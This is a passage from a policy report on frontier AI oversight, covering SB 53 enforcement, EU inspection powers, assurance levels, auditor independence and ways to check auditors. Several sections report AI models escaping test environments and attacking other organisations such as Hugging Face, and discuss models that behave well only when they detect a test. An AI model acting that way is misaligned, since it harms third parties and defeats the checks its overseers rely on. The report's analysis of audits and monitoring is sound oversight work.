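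In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and testing. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change might improve safety but would burden smaller competitors.

### What California's regulators can do

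When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

To win such a case, the state would have to establish which document was OpenAI's legal framework and what it required. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would probably also have to show that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI itself had no robust test for. The good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not the duty to follow the framework, but ambiguous wording could help a company defend itself against either charge.

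The state expected to have few people for this work. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, estimated it would need $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. The eight would include lawyers, analysts, legal secretaries and IT specialists. The department said it could not do the work without extra money. Its estimate seems to include handling incident reports, a task the final law gave to OES.

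The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists 6,093 positions and $1.3 billion for the whole department in the governor's proposed 2026–27 budget. Eight people would fill about one in 760 of those positions. OES would have 1,914 positions and $3 billion, but $2.4 billion of that is for grants and disaster funding. It runs the state's cybersecurity centre, which should help it understand reports of hacking, but its main job is responding to emergencies.

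New York City's regulator had the easier task of checking published bias audits, but it still missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found. California's regulator would have to judge whether a company's private tests justify its claims about a model, and SB 53 doesn't let the state test the model itself. The public will have trouble judging how well the regulator does this, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests and the yearly summaries that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027 will be anonymised.

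### The EU's powers and inquiries

European regulators have stronger powers than California's. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

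With these powers, a regulator in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could test the model's autonomy directly instead of arguing over the wording of a table. It would still need a sound test and specialists to run it, and governments find such specialists hard to recruit. The EU also relies on companies' own documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

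The Commission's first major cases may concern AI models that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could evaluate a finished model but might have no authority over the tests in which these models attacked other organisations.

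## Proposals for independent audits of frontier AI companies

California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it in 2025. By the end of 2026, Illinois had required yearly audits, a new California bill had proposed placing state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly supported outside scrutiny. These proposals differ in how much an auditor would see and who would control the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is the most detailed plan and addresses the two questions separately.

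### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence readers should place in each audit, and define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At the lowest level the auditor mostly believes what the company says, while at the highest the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
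|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Several key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing power, decisions and past incidents; staff from across the company | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
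| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | The inner workings of every model; training data; internal messages about safety; any process or decision | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the chips and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

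An audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead readers about the company. An auditor might test a public chatbot thoroughly while the company's own staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Or the public product might be well defended while thieves could copy the model from a poorly guarded internal server and run it without safeguards. Audits at higher levels rule out more of these mistakes because the auditor looks at more of the company.

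As of January 2026, outside assessors had reached only AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's work inside Anthropic that autumn came closer to AAL-2, but an AAL-2 auditor also tests the key systems directly and confirms that customers are getting the model that was tested. METR had no access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

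The top two levels are not yet feasible, partly because an auditor cannot be sure it knows about every model a company trains. The auditor could try to account for all the company's computing power, so that a secret training run would leave a gap in the records. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which could run for 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If its records account for 95% of that time, the missing 10.8 million chip-hours could be idle time and repairs, or 5,000 chips training a hidden model for the whole period. The auditor would need far more precise records to tell the difference.

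AAL-4 also requires records that stay trustworthy even if the company tries to falsify them. This takes chips that can produce proof of what they ran, and several audit teams that do not depend on one another. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to checking compliance with an arms-control treaty. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

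### Independence, accreditation and payment

Better access does not make an auditor more willing to criticise the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose safeguards similar to those in financial auditing:

- Lead auditors own no direct stake in the company, and everyone on the team discloses financial ties.
- People wait for a set period before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits, in either direction.
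- Audit firms keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid depending heavily on one client.
- Standard contracts stop companies from shopping for the auditor with the most convenient terms.
- A national body accredits auditors, inspects their work and can revoke their accreditation.

Some of these proposals will be hard to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. An audit firm whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal amounts would get 20% of its fees from each. Many people who understand frontier models also own shares in the companies that build them. The paper suggests that recent employees could work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors if a long waiting period would exclude too many experts.

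Even if an auditor's fee does not depend on the result, the auditor may still want to please the company in the hope of being hired again. The paper lists several other sources of funding, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors and a levy on the industry. Even a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million from a developer with sales of $10 billion, enough for about ten audits at the lowest AAL-2 price.

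Brundage and colleagues are particularly interested in payment by insurers or regulators. An insurer that covers a developer's losses has a reason to want to hear about problems, since it loses money if it underestimates the risk. But this incentive only extends to losses that the insurer covers, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would pay. Brundage and colleagues do not choose a payment model because there is little evidence on which works best, though they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they require someone other than the company to pay.

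### The laws and bills

Public summaries of the new laws and bills are clearer about whom auditors will examine than about who will choose and pay them.

| Measure | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Access | Who sees the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Bill |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer | Unclear | The act has rules on access to the results and their publication | Law |
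| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whoever commissions an audit, from a state registry | Unclear | Depends on future standards | Unclear | Law, but neither act requires an audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Under study | Under study | Under study | Under study | Law ordering a study of how to license auditors |
| California AB 1 | The state | Unclear | Evaluators work inside the company | Unclear | Bill, introduced 7 December 2026 |

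The Illinois act has gone furthest. It requires frontier developers to "conduct" independent audits every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on these measures. The word "conduct" suggests that developers will arrange and pay for the audits themselves, as employers do in New York City.

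California's two acts establish a profession of AI auditors before anyone is required to use them. According to Transparency Coalition, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 bars anyone not on the state's register from offering AI audits. The register does not have to be fully running until 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

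When Governor Newsom signed the acts in September 2026, he also asked a group of experts whether California should require evaluators inside the companies (Johnson, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). AB 1 would require them, and the state would assign them to developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services, which under SB 53 can only receive documents, could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training or use, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

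California's attorney general, who is sponsoring AB 1, recently sued OpenAI, claiming that it failed to secure and monitor the models that attacked Hugging Face during a test (White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A lawsuit can uncover a company's records after an attack, whereas an evaluator already inside the company might see the problem beforehand. A companion bill, SB 27, would make developers report each month how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures.

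Congress has similar proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. An auditor might therefore have to judge a company largely against its own policy, with the same room for dispute as in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. Another draft, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. A third, the Great American AI Act, could cancel some of California's requirements. Newsweek reports that this act would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years.

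### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow the improvement of their models. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed that each company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to do so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

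In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

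Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a somewhat weaker arrangement, in which governments would require each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. It also calls for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure that they have funding. But a developer that engages its own evaluator can presumably choose a friendly one.

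OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge the same day. Three days later the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz thought this was plausible. Because these promises are voluntary, a company can choose which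 one to measure itself against.

### Objections to auditors inside the company

Auditors who work beside a company's staff may come to see things as the staff do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Some of these ties already exist. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

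*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that the alternative to embedding evaluators is worse, because outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model shortly before release. The attack on Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound. Chiodo also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

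Amodei cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges replies that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Bank supervisors may also befriend the staff they oversee, but the bank cannot remove them. AB 1 would put evaluators in a similar position if the company cannot veto the state's choice of evaluator. Rotating evaluators between companies every few years would also weaken friendships, though there are few people to rotate.

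Chiodo objects that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. Amodei's ban on removing unfavourable findings helps, but an unfavourable finding can also contain trade secrets, and Anthropic would decide whether to treat it as unfavourable or as a trade secret. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment.

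Companies have secrets worth protecting, and an auditor that visits several competitors could leak one company's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from company mergers, in which a small team sees the most sensitive files in a closed room. The full report could then go to the board and sometimes to a regulator, while the public reads a shorter version. Requiring the regulator to approve each redaction would prevent the company from judging its own. The paper also recommends that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

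There may be too few auditors to carry out these proposals. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. Placing six people at each of four companies would take 24, roughly half of METR's staff even at the higher figure. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since otherwise nobody can check that role's work. A lead auditor could hire specialists from other organisations, but they would come from the same small group of experts.

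Audits also go out of date as developers change their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that list the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and that lapse or drop to a lower level when any of these changes materially. Auditors would review management and other things that change slowly once or twice a year, examine each major training run or release as it happened, and use software to monitor the product's behaviour for changes. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to void a certificate. Auditors will spend their time on trivial updates if the threshold is too low, but a developer can make many small changes that add up to a different system if it is too high.

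### Comparison with the pollution audits in Gujarat

The reform in Gujarat combined random assignment, payment from a central fund, back-checks and a bonus for accuracy. None of the AI proposals clearly has all four.

Of the state measures, only AB 1 clearly takes the choice of auditor away from the company. State officials could still assign a lenient evaluator to a company that lobbied them, which a random draw would prevent. California's register is a much weaker safeguard. It excludes unqualified auditors but lets a company pick the most lenient of the qualified ones. Gujarat's old system also required certified auditors, and they still left most violations unreported.

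No state measure clearly provides for central payment. METR's work at Anthropic is unpaid, so METR does not depend on the company for fees, but it still depends on it for access. The amount auditors are paid also matters, as it did in Gujarat. If a law required work at the level of AAL-2 but a fund paid only the price of AAL-1, even honest auditors would have to do less thorough work than the law required.

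The proposals mostly lack back-checks of auditors' work, and none pays auditors more for being accurate. At AAL-2, an auditor re-runs some of the company's own tests, which checks the company but not the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and their proposed oversight body could inspect audits. They reserve independent verification by several teams for AAL-4.

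### What could serve as a back-check

The simplest way to check a company's results is to repeat a random sample of its tests. Suppose a company reports 50 tests and misreports 5 of them. An auditor who repeats 10 at random has a 69% chance of catching at least one false result. If the company misreports only one, the chance falls to 20%, so the penalty would need to be large to deter misreporting. Repeating tests works when they give stable answers, as exam questions for AI models do, but it may fail if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

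For such models, Chiodo recommends finding a way "to sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Auditors inside a company could do this by reading records of ordinary use. However, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research lab Transluce, told Krywko that sampling does not let auditors anticipate problems. Records show only what a model has already done, but auditors can use tests to put it in situations that have not come up yet.

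Records would also let two auditors check each other's work even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose both search the same records for dangerous behaviour without consulting each other. The first finds 20 cases, the second finds 15, and 10 cases are on both lists. The first auditor found 10 of the second's 15 cases, or two thirds. If that share holds for all cases, there are about 30, and the two auditors together found 25 and missed 5. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The number missed would probably be higher, because well-hidden cases are hard for both auditors to find, but a regulator would at least learn that the first auditor had missed a third or more of the cases.

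A regulator could also plant faults and count how many an auditor finds. METR's researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring software in a similar way, by acting as a misbehaving AI. A trusted team could hide records of staged misbehaviour among real records, or train a model to have a secret harmful habit. If the auditor found 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimated miss rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. Real faults may be subtler than planted ones, so this method too would probably underestimate the auditor's miss rate.

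Either method could support an accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat. The bonus would have to penalize false alarms as well as missed faults, because an auditor paid only for finding faults could report everything as suspicious.
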